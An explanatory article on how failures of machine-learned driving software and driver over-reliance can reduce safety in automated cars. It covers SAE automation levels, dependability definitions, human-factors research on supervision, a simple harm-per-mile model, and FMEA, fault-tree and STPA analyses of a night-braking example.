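# How AI failures and driver over-reliance can reduce safety in automated driving, and how such failures are forecast

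## Faults, forecasts and reliance in automated driving

Automated driving is the use of sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Much of the software now comes from machine learning, in which a program learns how to behave from many examples of traffic instead of following rules written by hand. Many researchers and manufacturers expect automation to reduce crashes, since computers do not drink or fall asleep. But it can also make driving more dangerous. The software can behave wrongly in situations its makers did not foresee, and people can rely on it more than its performance justifies, or give up on it after a few bad experiences and lose whatever protection it offered.

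Engineers try to estimate the danger from AI failures in advance, which they call fault forecasting. Driver over-reliance is mostly a matter for psychologists. The two problems combine in any car where the driver is the last safeguard against a software mistake, so it helps to begin with what the driver and the software are each supposed to do.

### Who does the driving

The usual reference is SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard from an association of vehicle engineers. It defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation wherever a human could drive). The levels differ in who does which part of the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of driving. The ISO edition of the same text, available as iTeh's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, lists the parts of this task as steering, controlling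 speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination.

In Level 2, or partial, automation, the system steers and controls speed, for example by keeping a car in its lane on a motorway and at a set distance from the car in front. The driver does everything else, including watching the road, supervising the system and stepping in whenever necessary. These duties stay the same when a system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, as some do. US law never formally prohibited hands-free driving, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), and companies such as Tesla offer it while the driver remains liable. SAE International assigns roles by the design of the system and the instructions to the user, so a driver who is looking at a phone still has the driver's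 role.

*If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo as the standard example of Level 4. In a driverless Waymo taxi, the system performs the whole driving task and the "fallback", which is the response when a part breaks or the car can no longer continue within its limits. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle with a failed component turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. Everyone on board is a passenger, even someone in the driver's seat. If the car stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant can look through the cameras, see that it is an empty bag and tell the system to carry on, but the system does the driving throughout. Waymo had covered 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). *Waymo opens up about safety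 tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that the company argues from its crash record that its cars are statistically safer than human drivers.

Level 3 falls between these cases. The system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Carmakers are backing away from it. S&P Global reports that BMW is discontinuing its version in this year's 7 Series, that Mercedes-Benz will probably drop its own from two models, and that Stellantis shelved its plans in 2025. The systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and, until recently, worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved German motorways.

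Those restrictions are an example of an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. Partial automation and driverless taxis both have one. With partial automation, the driver has to notice when conditions don't suit the system, whereas a driverless taxi has to detect the problem itself and get to a safe stop. The levels don't measure how well either arrangement works, so a higher number does not mean a safer car.

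AI's share of the work also differs between partial automation and driverless taxis. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, describe driving software as a chain that processes raw sensor data, identifies objects, works out the vehicle's own position, predicts what others will do, plans a path and turns the plan into steering and braking. A driverless taxi needs the whole chain, while partial automation needs only enough of it to keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, because a human covers what the software misses. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov, in remarks published by the investment firm a16z, credits transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) with extending machine learning from perception to prediction and planning. Waymo (2026) describes a system with two parts. A fast part combines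 sensor data for immediate control, while a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, supplies hints about unusual scenes. This model is too slow and too poor at judging space to drive the car itself.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that competitors who rely on a single network from sensors to steering are taking extra risk. He is not a neutral judge of competitors, but his remark about hallucination applies to Waymo's models as well.

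### From fault to failure

People use "fault", "error" and "failure" interchangeably in conversation, which makes it hard to say what went wrong in a crash. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions, which were written for computing systems in general. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

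In a hypothetical case, a company trains its software to detect lorries and instructs the people labelling the pictures to draw a box around the lorry's body and ignore the cargo. This instruction is the fault, and training carries it into the network. It has no effect for months because cargo rarely sticks out. The fault becomes active when a car running the software approaches a stationary lorry loaded with steel beams that extend four metres past the tailgate at windscreen height. The software places the back of the lorry at the tailgate, so its map of the road contains an error, showing free space in the four metres that the beams occupy. The planning software uses this map to choose a stopping point two metres behind the tailgate. The failure is that the car brakes gently and too late, and the consequence is a collision in which the beams go through the windscreen.

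The detector's wrong output is a failure of the detector but an external fault for the planner, so the chain can repeat through many components. Errors often have no visible effect. If another car had stood between the two vehicles, the map would have been just as wrong, but nobody would have noticed. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most faults left in large, complex software are elusive, meaning that they depend on rare combinations of conditions and are hard to reproduce.

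The network's output also matched the labelling instructions. Under the 2004 definitions this doesn't rule out a failure, because a service can fail when the specification describes the intended function badly. SAE International defines "system failure" more narrowly, excluding temporary lapses in Level 1 and 2 systems that result from inherent design limits. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report, in SAE's terms, that its system had not failed, even after a crash in which the car plainly did the wrong thing. The broader definition is more useful for safety because the distinction doesn't protect the driver.

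Avižienis and colleagues group the defences into four "means". Fault prevention keeps faults out, for instance through better labelling instructions. Fault removal finds and corrects existing faults, perhaps by testing the network on lorries with long loads. Fault tolerance avoids failure despite a fault. For example, a laser scanner might detect something solid and override the map. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will take effect and what harm they will do.

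In partial automation, the driver also provides fault tolerance. An attentive driver will see the beams and brake. A driver who is reading a message does not provide that protection, even though the software is the same. In a driverless taxi, the machine has to provide the protection.

### What forecasting can and cannot do

Forecasting can be qualitative or probabilistic. Qualitative forecasting identifies, classifies and ranks the ways a system could fail and the combinations of events that would cause those failures. Probabilistic forecasting estimates the probability of failure from mathematical models, tests or, usually, both, because a model needs data on how the system's parts behave.

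Trinh, Cürüklü and Ekström, who worked on autonomous robots, forecast failures by modelling the time until one occurs with an exponential distribution. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). Ranjbar and colleagues list a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour for the strictest class in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. At that rate, the probability of at least one failure in 10,000 hours of driving is about 1 in 10,000.

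This is reasonable for a component that breaks at random, but much less so for the labelling fault, which is in every car from the first day and shows whenever a lorry with a long load is in the way. The fault's rate depends on where the cars drive, so an estimate from a quiet suburb could be badly wrong near a steelworks. For this reason, Avižienis and colleagues say that test conditions should be representative of actual use.

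In 2004 they also wrote that engineers considered it unfeasible to evaluate safety with respect to accidental development faults, or could do so only with results that meant little, because there was no accepted basis in probability theory. Bad training data is a development fault, and machine learning has not made the evaluation easier. In 2026, Ranjbar and colleagues noted that data on rare failures and unsafe scenarios are scarce, that models may perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions, and that their opacity makes their decisions hard to justify. It is therefore worth asking how any single safety figure for a learned driving system was obtained.

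### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

In engineering, Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence". One system depends on another to the extent that the other's dependability affects its own, and the dependence is accepted if someone judges it tolerable, even unthinkingly or unwillingly. They add that the less a system does to guard against another's failures, the more it trusts that system. By this measure, a driver who reads messages while the car steers itself trusts the car a great deal, even if he tells a researcher otherwise.

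Psychologists distinguish trust from reliance, which the engineers treat as the same thing. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, and it depends on trust but also on workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on. A tired driver may rely on a system she doesn't much trust, and a driver who enjoys driving may never use a system he considers excellent. The psychologists' terms are better for research on drivers because a questionnaire measures trust, while a camera pointed at the driver's eyes measures something closer to reliance, and results from one do not automatically apply to the other.

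Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the automation can do "overtrust", and trust that falls short of it "distrust". The behaviour that matches overtrust is over-reliance, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call "misuse". It can lead people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions, and it does not require bad intentions. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Parasuraman and Riley list workload and the automation's own reliability among the factors that affect monitoring, so people may watch a system less carefully if it rarely goes wrong.

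Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and it is commonly caused by false alarms. When real danger is rare, most warnings can be false even if the system is accurate. Suppose a collision warning sounds in 99 of 100 true emergencies and in only 1 of 100 harmless situations. If one situation in a thousand is a true emergency, about ten of every eleven warnings will be false. A driver might understandably switch such a system off, but would then lose a warning that nearly always works in a true emergency.

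Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it. The term is useful because people tend to blame the driver for misuse, but abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

### An early count of the research

*A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence on Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues, 2019) examined where researchers stood on whether AI makes autonomous vehicles safer. The search, which ran to April 2018, returned 4,870 papers, 3,999 of them from SpringerLink, where searches could not be restricted to titles, abstracts and keywords. Applying that restriction left 230 papers, and removing duplicates left 97. The team then excluded book chapters, editorials and similar items, followed by off-topic papers, which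 left 59.

Of these, 48 presented AI as lowering safety risks and 11 as raising them. The 48 included 21 papers on sensors and perception and 13 on navigation and control. Of the 11, five concerned fault forecasting, four ethics and policy, and two "dependability and trust". Those last two deal with safety problems and with keeping unpredictable software robust, and have little to do with drivers' attitudes. The review also misquotes the 2004 definition of trust as "accepted dependability".

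The split of 48 optimistic papers to 11 pessimistic ones doesn't establish that AI lowers risk, because the team sorted papers by the position each took. A paper on better lane detection could count as evidence of lower risk without measuring crashes. Every paper about an individual component was optimistic, while all 11 pessimistic papers looked at the whole system, where interactions between components and people can cause trouble. The search also required a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", so it would miss studies of driver behaviour that don't use such terms.

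The minority's evidence was also thin. Most of the 11 were theoretical, and only three presented practical work. One was a simple simulation of crash ethics, another was a preliminary method for choosing test cases, and the third reported no findings from real experiments. The two camps' claims were often compatible, because a network can detect pedestrians better than any earlier method and still fail in ways that nobody knows how to predict.

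## The argument that more automation can mean less safety

The argument rests on two problems: engineers cannot reliably predict how often or where learned software will fail, and drivers get worse at catching its failures as they become rarer. Neither problem alone shows that automation makes driving more dangerous, because unpredictable software may still fail very rarely, and an inattentive driver does no harm in a car that never needs the driver to take over. Whether the two problems together outweigh the benefits of automation depends on how large they are.

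### Why learned software is hard to forecast

Engineers usually test a component against a specification, a written statement of what it should do. Nobody has written a specification for recognising pedestrians that covers every coat, wheelchair and half-hidden child, which is largely why companies use machine learning instead. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, point out that the requirements of such software are implicit in its training data. A tester can count how many pictures the network labels correctly, but has no list of requirements for judging whether the pictures cover the right cases. They also call learned software brittle and hard to interpret, and note that some of its algorithms are nondeterministic, so a test may not give the same result twice.

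In March 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. Mary Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US highway safety agency, gives Cruise's explanation in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. The model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The car's lidar, a laser scanner, had detected the bus correctly, but the model discarded the reading. Cummings also warns of "model drift", in which real conditions come to differ from the training data. For example, a fleet's software can perform worse after the fleet moves to a city with different buses, even if the code is unchanged.

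More testing helps only up to a point. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, low sun or a missing lane marking, give more than a million combinations. IDA, an American defence research institute, considers the range of situations too large to test exhaustively and too irregular for standard statistical sampling to guarantee coverage. The range grows even faster when a human shares the task, because the same junction is a different test with a distracted driver than with an attentive one. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) add that passing a set of tests shows only that the software is free of the bugs those tests can find.

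Faults in learned software also spread differently from human mistakes, because every car running the same version shares them. Suppose a city opens a road with an odd layout, and 10,000 people drive along it, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of misreading it dangerously. On average, one of them will. If 10,000 cars instead run one version of the software, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that this version misreads the layout, the expected number of mistakes is still one. But almost certainly no car will misread the road, and in the rare case that one does, they all will until somebody intervenes. Years of good driving elsewhere would not reveal the fault. A shared cause can also stop many cars at once, as happened when 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their remote-operations centre.

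The usual defence is diversity. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) recommends using backup components that work in different ways, combining several sources of information, and monitoring the software as it runs. *Automated vehicles* (2026) also recommends diversity to protect against "common cause failures", in which one cause disables several safeguards. But diverse sensors did not prevent the Cruise crash, which happened because of how the software used their readings. One advantage of shared software is that a company that finds a fault can correct it in every car, which would not be possible with 10,000 human drivers.

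Small forecasting errors can matter a great deal. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) compares failures of perception with failures of the driving policy, the software that decides what the car does. Policy failure rates of only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ led to a much higher probability of an accident than perception failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. In the worst case, at a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of an accident exceeded 3% after 9,100 hours. The paper describes this as poor safety and predicts that a rate of 10⁻⁶ would be very hard to demonstrate.

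That judgement looks harsh compared with human driving. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives the average time between injury crashes in the United States as about 50,000 vehicle hours. At a constant rate, a vehicle would have about a 17% chance of at least one injury crash in 9,100 hours. The figures are not directly comparable, because the simulation covers only certain hazards at intersections, but a forecast can sound alarming simply because it lacks a human baseline.

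### Why people supervise automation badly

The classic account of the human side of this argument is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. An irony, in her sense, is a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough. The operator keeps the rest, including noticing when the automation goes wrong and taking over. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea to other remedies, such as training and procedures, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to reduce.

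Bainbridge argued that taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator who has spent months watching may have become inexperienced, and inexperienced operators overcorrect, so the process swings around its target instead of settling. Something is usually wrong when a takeover is needed, so the operator needs more skill than normal. She also mentioned a concern that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire. The same could happen to people who learn to drive in cars that steer themselves.

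The operator also needs to know what is going on. Bainbridge wrote that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A driver who looks up from a phone has far less time to work out who is in the next lane and how fast they are going. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who are not in control lose "situation awareness", their grasp of what is happening around them and what the machine is doing about it, so they react late or do the wrong thing. *Considering human/machine interactions*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, puts the time for a comfortable takeover at 8 to 10 seconds. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds, and that if none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the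 plant.

Even noticing the failure is difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950, which indicated that after about half an hour even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display on which very little happened. The limit may be different for driving, since a road usually offers more to look at. Bainbridge's answer was an automatic alarm, but this raised the question of who would notice when the alarm stopped working. She was also sceptical of making operators keep a log, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that safety bodies and regulators have pushed for steering-wheel sensors and driver-facing cameras. These have a similar weakness, because a driver can hold the wheel and face the road while thinking about something else.

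Trust makes this worse over time. Lee and See describe a feedback loop in which people rely on automation, see it work and come to trust it. They then check it less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. A driver's own experience does little to correct this. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of 10 per million miles, about 90% of drivers will cover 10,000 miles without meeting one. At 1 per million miles, about 99% will. Most owners of either car would therefore go a year without a dangerous failure, although one car is ten times as dangerous without supervision.

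The experimental evidence is mixed, but it suggests that doing other tasks is a major reason people miss automation failures. In the studies that Lee and See review, people who had several jobs to do alongside highly reliable automation often missed its failures. Experiments with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults gave the same result. But people whose only task was monitoring detected almost all failures. Monitoring is officially the only task of a driver using partial automation, but the driver can easily take on another, such as using a phone. Bloomfield and colleagues also describe a healthcare case study in which operators remained prone to errors caused by the automation even if they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust it.

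Researchers also disagree about how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. A meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies, found that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes performance worse when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning tested it with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, and in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) they called the support for it in complex work weak. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, arguing that the experiment was not a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning remained sceptical in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Ordinary drivers have much less training than nuclear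 operators, so the simulator result is only modest reassurance about cars.

### Harm per mile

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, join the two halves for test vehicles with a safety driver. The danger depends on how often the automation fails and how often the supervisor fails to deal with it. They warn that these are connected, because supervision becomes harder as the automation matures, and suggest a similar analysis for advanced production cars. In its simplest form, the model is

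H = f × m

where f is the number of dangerous automation failures per million miles, m is the chance that the driver misses one, and H is the resulting number of harmful events per million miles. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Dangerous failures per million miles (f) | Share the driver misses (m) | Harmful events per million miles (H) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
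| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

If failures fall from 100 to 10 per million miles but the share the driver misses rises from 1% to 20%, harm doubles, because missed failures rise from 1 to 2 per million miles. With f as the failure rate and m as the miss rate, harm is unchanged when f₁m₁ = f₂m₂, or m₂/m₁ = f₁/f₂. The improvement reduces harm only if the miss rate grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate shrinks. At 10 failures per million miles, the driver must miss less than 10% of them for harm to fall. If the driver misses 20%, the software must fail fewer than 5 times per million miles.

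H also can never exceed f, because m cannot exceed 100%. Once the software fails less than once per million miles, the car is safer than the original car in the table even if the driver is asleep. The danger is therefore greatest at intermediate failure rates, where failures are too rare to keep drivers alert but still common enough to make inattention dangerous. A manufacturer that improves its software gradually may have to pass through this range while customers are using the cars.

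The share of failures that drivers miss can rise even if drivers are as careful as before. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that safety drivers report the faults they can easily see and engineers then fix them, leaving the ones that are hard to spot. Suppose 90 of 100 failures are obvious and the driver catches them all, but misses one of the other 10. Fixing the obvious failures raises the miss rate from 1% to 10%, but the harm stays the same, at one missed failure, because the driver was already catching every failure the engineers removed. Harm increases only if drivers get worse at catching the remaining failures or the new software introduces failures of its own.

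The multiplication can also mislead if the two numbers come from different conditions. A driver who catches 99% of failures on a clear morning may catch far fewer in low sun, when a camera is also likely to perform poorly. The value of m therefore has to come from situations in which the software fails.

### Compared with driving unaided

A car can become more dangerous than its previous version and still be safer than one without automation. In 2013, human driving in the United States produced 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the research organisation RAND. That is 0.77 injuries per million miles. Comparing it with H requires two more quantities: s, the average number of injuries per missed failure, and r, the injuries per million miles that happen with the automation on but for other reasons, such as another driver running into the car. Automation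 is safer than unaided driving if

f × m × s + r < 0.77

Suppose r is 0.5 and one missed failure in ten injures somebody. The older software, with 100 failures, then causes 0.6 injuries per million miles, and the newer software, with 10 failures, causes 0.7. Both rates are below the human average, although the newer software is worse. If one missed failure in four injures somebody, the rates rise to 0.75 and 1.0, and only the older software stays below the average. The result therefore depends on how severe the missed failures are, which a count of failures does not measure. It also depends on the baseline. RAND's average covers every kind of road, so a system that works mainly on motorways should be compared with unaided driving on motorways.

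### When no driver supervises

The half of the argument about drivers doesn't apply to driverless operation, because nobody on board has to stay vigilant or practise taking over. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, argues that systems relying on human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones, because people make poor safety drivers and have no formal training in their own cars' automation. It also doubts that companies can safely reach full automation in stages with a human as the backup.

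The vehicle then has to catch its own failures. In the model, m becomes the chance that the car's built-in safeguards miss a dangerous failure, and f has to include problems that drivers used to handle. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* explains that safety arguments for ordinary vehicle equipment often assume a competent driver who will cope with a malfunction. Without that driver, the software has to handle problems such as a burst tyre. A company that adds automation to another manufacturer's vehicle may not know which assumptions that manufacturer relied on.

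A safeguard's miss rate can change when the main software improves, even without any lapse in attention. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that a safety subsystem's chance of success depends on which situations the learned functions pass to it. If engineers remove the errors that the safeguard handled well, the remaining errors may be ones it handles badly. For example, a remote assistant can help a car that has already stopped, but is little use in the last second before a collision.

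### The case for automation

Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) summarise the opposing argument that a machine does not get tired, drunk or distracted, and can make better split-second decisions. Automation could reduce the harm from car and light-truck crashes, which killed more than 37,000 people and injured 2.7 million in the United States in 2017.

Supporters often add that human error causes 94% of crashes. Cummings objects that the highway safety agency, which published the figure, described the driver's error as the last event in a chain, not the cause of the crash. She is right that the figure doesn't show how many crashes automation would prevent. But a system that reliably avoids that last error will often prevent the crash, even if bad lighting or poor road design also contributed. Cummings also objects that automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors, and Parasuraman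 and Riley made a similar point in 1997. This is true, but automation still makes driving safer if the programmers' errors hurt fewer people.

Drivers were also inattentive before automation. Partial automation will usually keep the car in its lane while the driver looks down at a phone, which an ordinary car cannot do. The same lapse can therefore be less dangerous with the system on, which lowers r in the model. This benefit shrinks if drivers look away more because the car is steering, a form of what Bloomfield and colleagues call risk compensation.

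Drivers may also adapt better than Bainbridge's argument suggests. Lee and See report that trust tends to reflect a system's worst behaviour, so one bad scare can make a driver much less complacent. People can also learn to work with a predictable fault. For example, a driver might take the wheel before a bend that the car always handles badly. In one experiment, 10 minutes of manual control substantially improved people's later detection of failures. In another, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of failures, against 18.7% for those who scored low, which is evidence against the idea that a trusting person is necessarily a bad supervisor. Some reduction in monitoring may even be sensible, because monitoring takes effort and a reliable system needs less of it.

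High reliability is the best answer to the argument that more automation can mean less safety, because a car that almost never fails dangerously rarely needs a driver to take over. But it is hard to show that a particular car is that reliable, because this requires forecasting how often it will fail dangerously.

### Measurements that would decide between them

The most useful study of partial automation would follow the same drivers through successive versions of the software, recording every dangerous failure and whether the driver caught it. An update that cut failures tenfold would improve safety if the miss rate rose threefold, but reduce it if the miss rate rose twentyfold. The failures would have to be about as rare as they are in ordinary use, because staging one every ten minutes would probably keep drivers alert. The study would also have to separate obvious failures from subtle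 ones, since the miss rate could rise either because drivers were paying less attention or because engineers had fixed the failures that were easiest to notice.

Researchers would also need to compare injuries per mile with the automation on and off, for similar drivers and cars on the same roads in the same weather. They should count miles driven by hand in cars with automation, since any loss of skill would show up there. For driverless cars, they would not need to measure supervision, but they would need a comparable injury rate and a record of how often one fault affects many vehicles. A fleet could have a low average injury rate for years and still have a fault that no road conditions have yet triggered.

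## Finding faults by analysis and simulation

Engineers start looking for dangerous failures long before a car reaches the public, first on paper and then in simulation. Braking for a stopped car at night illustrates the methods well because it is easy to describe and depends heavily on a neural network. In this example, a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a dark road, and a broken-down, unlit car is standing in its lane. The moving car has a radar and a camera, and a neural network detects vehicles in the camera images. Planning software combines the two sources and operates the brakes. Braking at 6 m/s² takes about 52 metres and half a second of processing adds 12.5, so the software has to detect the stopped car from at least 65 metres away. These figures, and the scores and probabilities given below for this example, are illustrative.

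### Going through the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, an engineer writes down how it could fail, why, and what would happen to the car. In a common version, the engineer scores each failure's severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5, then multiplies the three scores to get a number from 1 to 125 for ranking the failures.

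| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity × probability × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Lens fogs over | Network receives a useless image | 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 |
| Neural network | Misses a stopped, unlit car | Car does not brake | 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 |
| Brakes | Pressure builds too slowly | Car stops too late | 5 × 1 × 2 = 10 |

FMEA suits the brakes, which can fail in only a few ways and have a long service record. The row for the network is correct but not very helpful. "Misses a stopped car" could mean a car parked at an angle, a car with its boot open or a car half hidden by a warning triangle. Nobody can complete this list, because the network has no written specification. The probability score of 3 is a guess. Multiplying the scores can also mislead, since a rare fatal failure (5 × 1) gets the same score as a frequent harmless one (1 × 5).

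FMEA also considers failures one at a time. Suppose the designers made the radar software ignore stationary objects so that the car would not brake for bridges and road signs. The radar is then working as designed when it ignores a stopped car, so the FMEA does not list this as a failure. The design is dangerous only in combination with a network that misses stopped cars.

### Working back from the crash

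Fault tree analysis goes in the opposite direction, from an accident (the "top event") back to its possible causes. An OR gate means that any one of several causes is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur. In the example, the car fails to brake if the brakes fail, or if the network and the radar both miss the stopped car. Per encounter with such a car, the probability is roughly

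P(no braking) = P(brakes fail) + P(network misses) × P(radar misses)

If the brakes fail with a probability of 10⁻⁶, the network with 10⁻³ and the radar with 10⁻², the combined probability of failure is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in about 91,000 encounters. This calculation multiplies the network's and the radar's probabilities, which is valid only if they fail independently. If the radar software discards half of the stopped cars that the network misses, the combined probability rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,000. That is some 45 times higher, even though the network and the brakes are as reliable as before.

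In partial automation, the AND gate has another condition, which is that the driver also overlooks the stopped car. If the driver overlooks 20% of stopped cars, whether or not the sensors detect them, the probability falls to about 10⁻⁴. If the driver overlooks 60% of the cars that the sensors miss, because an unlit car is hard for people to see too, the probability is 3 × 10⁻⁴. The driver offers no protection against the brake failure, because the pedal works the same brakes.

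A fault tree can include a neural network if engineers define the network's failure suitably. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system that has to recognise a sign. Its tree has separate entries for insufficient network performance and random hardware failure, and it distinguishes false detections from missed ones. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) similarly analyses dangerous braking behaviour in a car, where the causes are errors that exceed a threshold: losing track of an object, underestimating speed, or both at once. It treats the combined case separately, so it does not assume that errors occur one at a time.

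Engineers can also work backwards through a fault tree to set reliability targets for components. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) began with HAZOP, a structured brainstorming method in which experts apply guide words such as "no" or "too much" to each intended function. They turned the resulting hazards into fault trees, set a tolerable probability for each top event and divided it among the components. The neural network's share is its maximum allowed failure probability. If the network exceeds it, engineers retrain the network or improve another component.

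To check the target, Dong and colleagues use the probability that the network misclassifies a randomly chosen input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the network gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Op(x), the "operational profile", gives the probability of each input in actual use. Suppose the network misses one lit car in 10,000 and one unlit car in 100. Then λ is about 0.0002 if 1% of the stopped cars are unlit and about 0.0011 if 10% are, more than five times as high even though the software is the same.

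The definition also treats successive inputs as independent, which video frames are not. If a network had an independent 10% chance of missing the stopped car in each frame, it would miss the car in ten successive frames only once in ten billion attempts. In practice, whatever hid the car in one frame will probably still hide it in the next. Counting errors per frame can therefore make a network look far safer than counting errors per stopped car.

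*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) accepts that a perception system may occasionally miss an object, and notes that estimating such failure rates for reliable components takes large amounts of data. It therefore recommends stating the uncertainty of each estimate. This is sensible, because the fault tree calculation is the same whether the rates entered are measured or guessed.

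### When every part works as designed

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe five steps. The engineers define the accidents they want to avoid, draw the control loops, identify unsafe control actions, work out what could cause them, and write safety requirements. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which look like this for the brakes:

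| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | The software does not brake for the stopped car |
| Provided when it creates a hazard | The software brakes hard for a shadow, with a lorry close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software detects the stopped car at 50 metres and hits it at about 48 km/h |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software releases the brakes when glare hides the car for a second |

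The last two rows are easy to overlook in a fault tree whose only outcomes are "brakes" and "does not brake". When the engineers look for causes of the first row, they also find the radar problem, because they have to ask what information the planning software has about stationary objects. In a partially automated car, the driver is another controller, so they also have to ask why the driver might not brake. After an hour in which the car has slowed smoothly behind moving traffic, the driver might assume that it has noticed the stopped car too. FMEA would find this cause only if somebody listed the driver as a part.

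*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) argues that FMEA and fault trees are inadequate for hazards that come from interactions between components, software failures or human error. This is slightly overstated, because the fault tree above handled the radar problem adequately once someone had noticed it, and it produced a probability, which STPA doesn't. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo lists FMEA, fault trees and STPA among its available methods. It considers STPA important for complex systems, and it also developed its own method for the software that decides how the car behaves.

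Evidence that STPA finds more is limited. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply the three methods to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA led to a wider variety of software safety requirements, but took inexperienced analysts longer. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results. Neither team counted the faults that later caused accidents, which would be the most useful measure.

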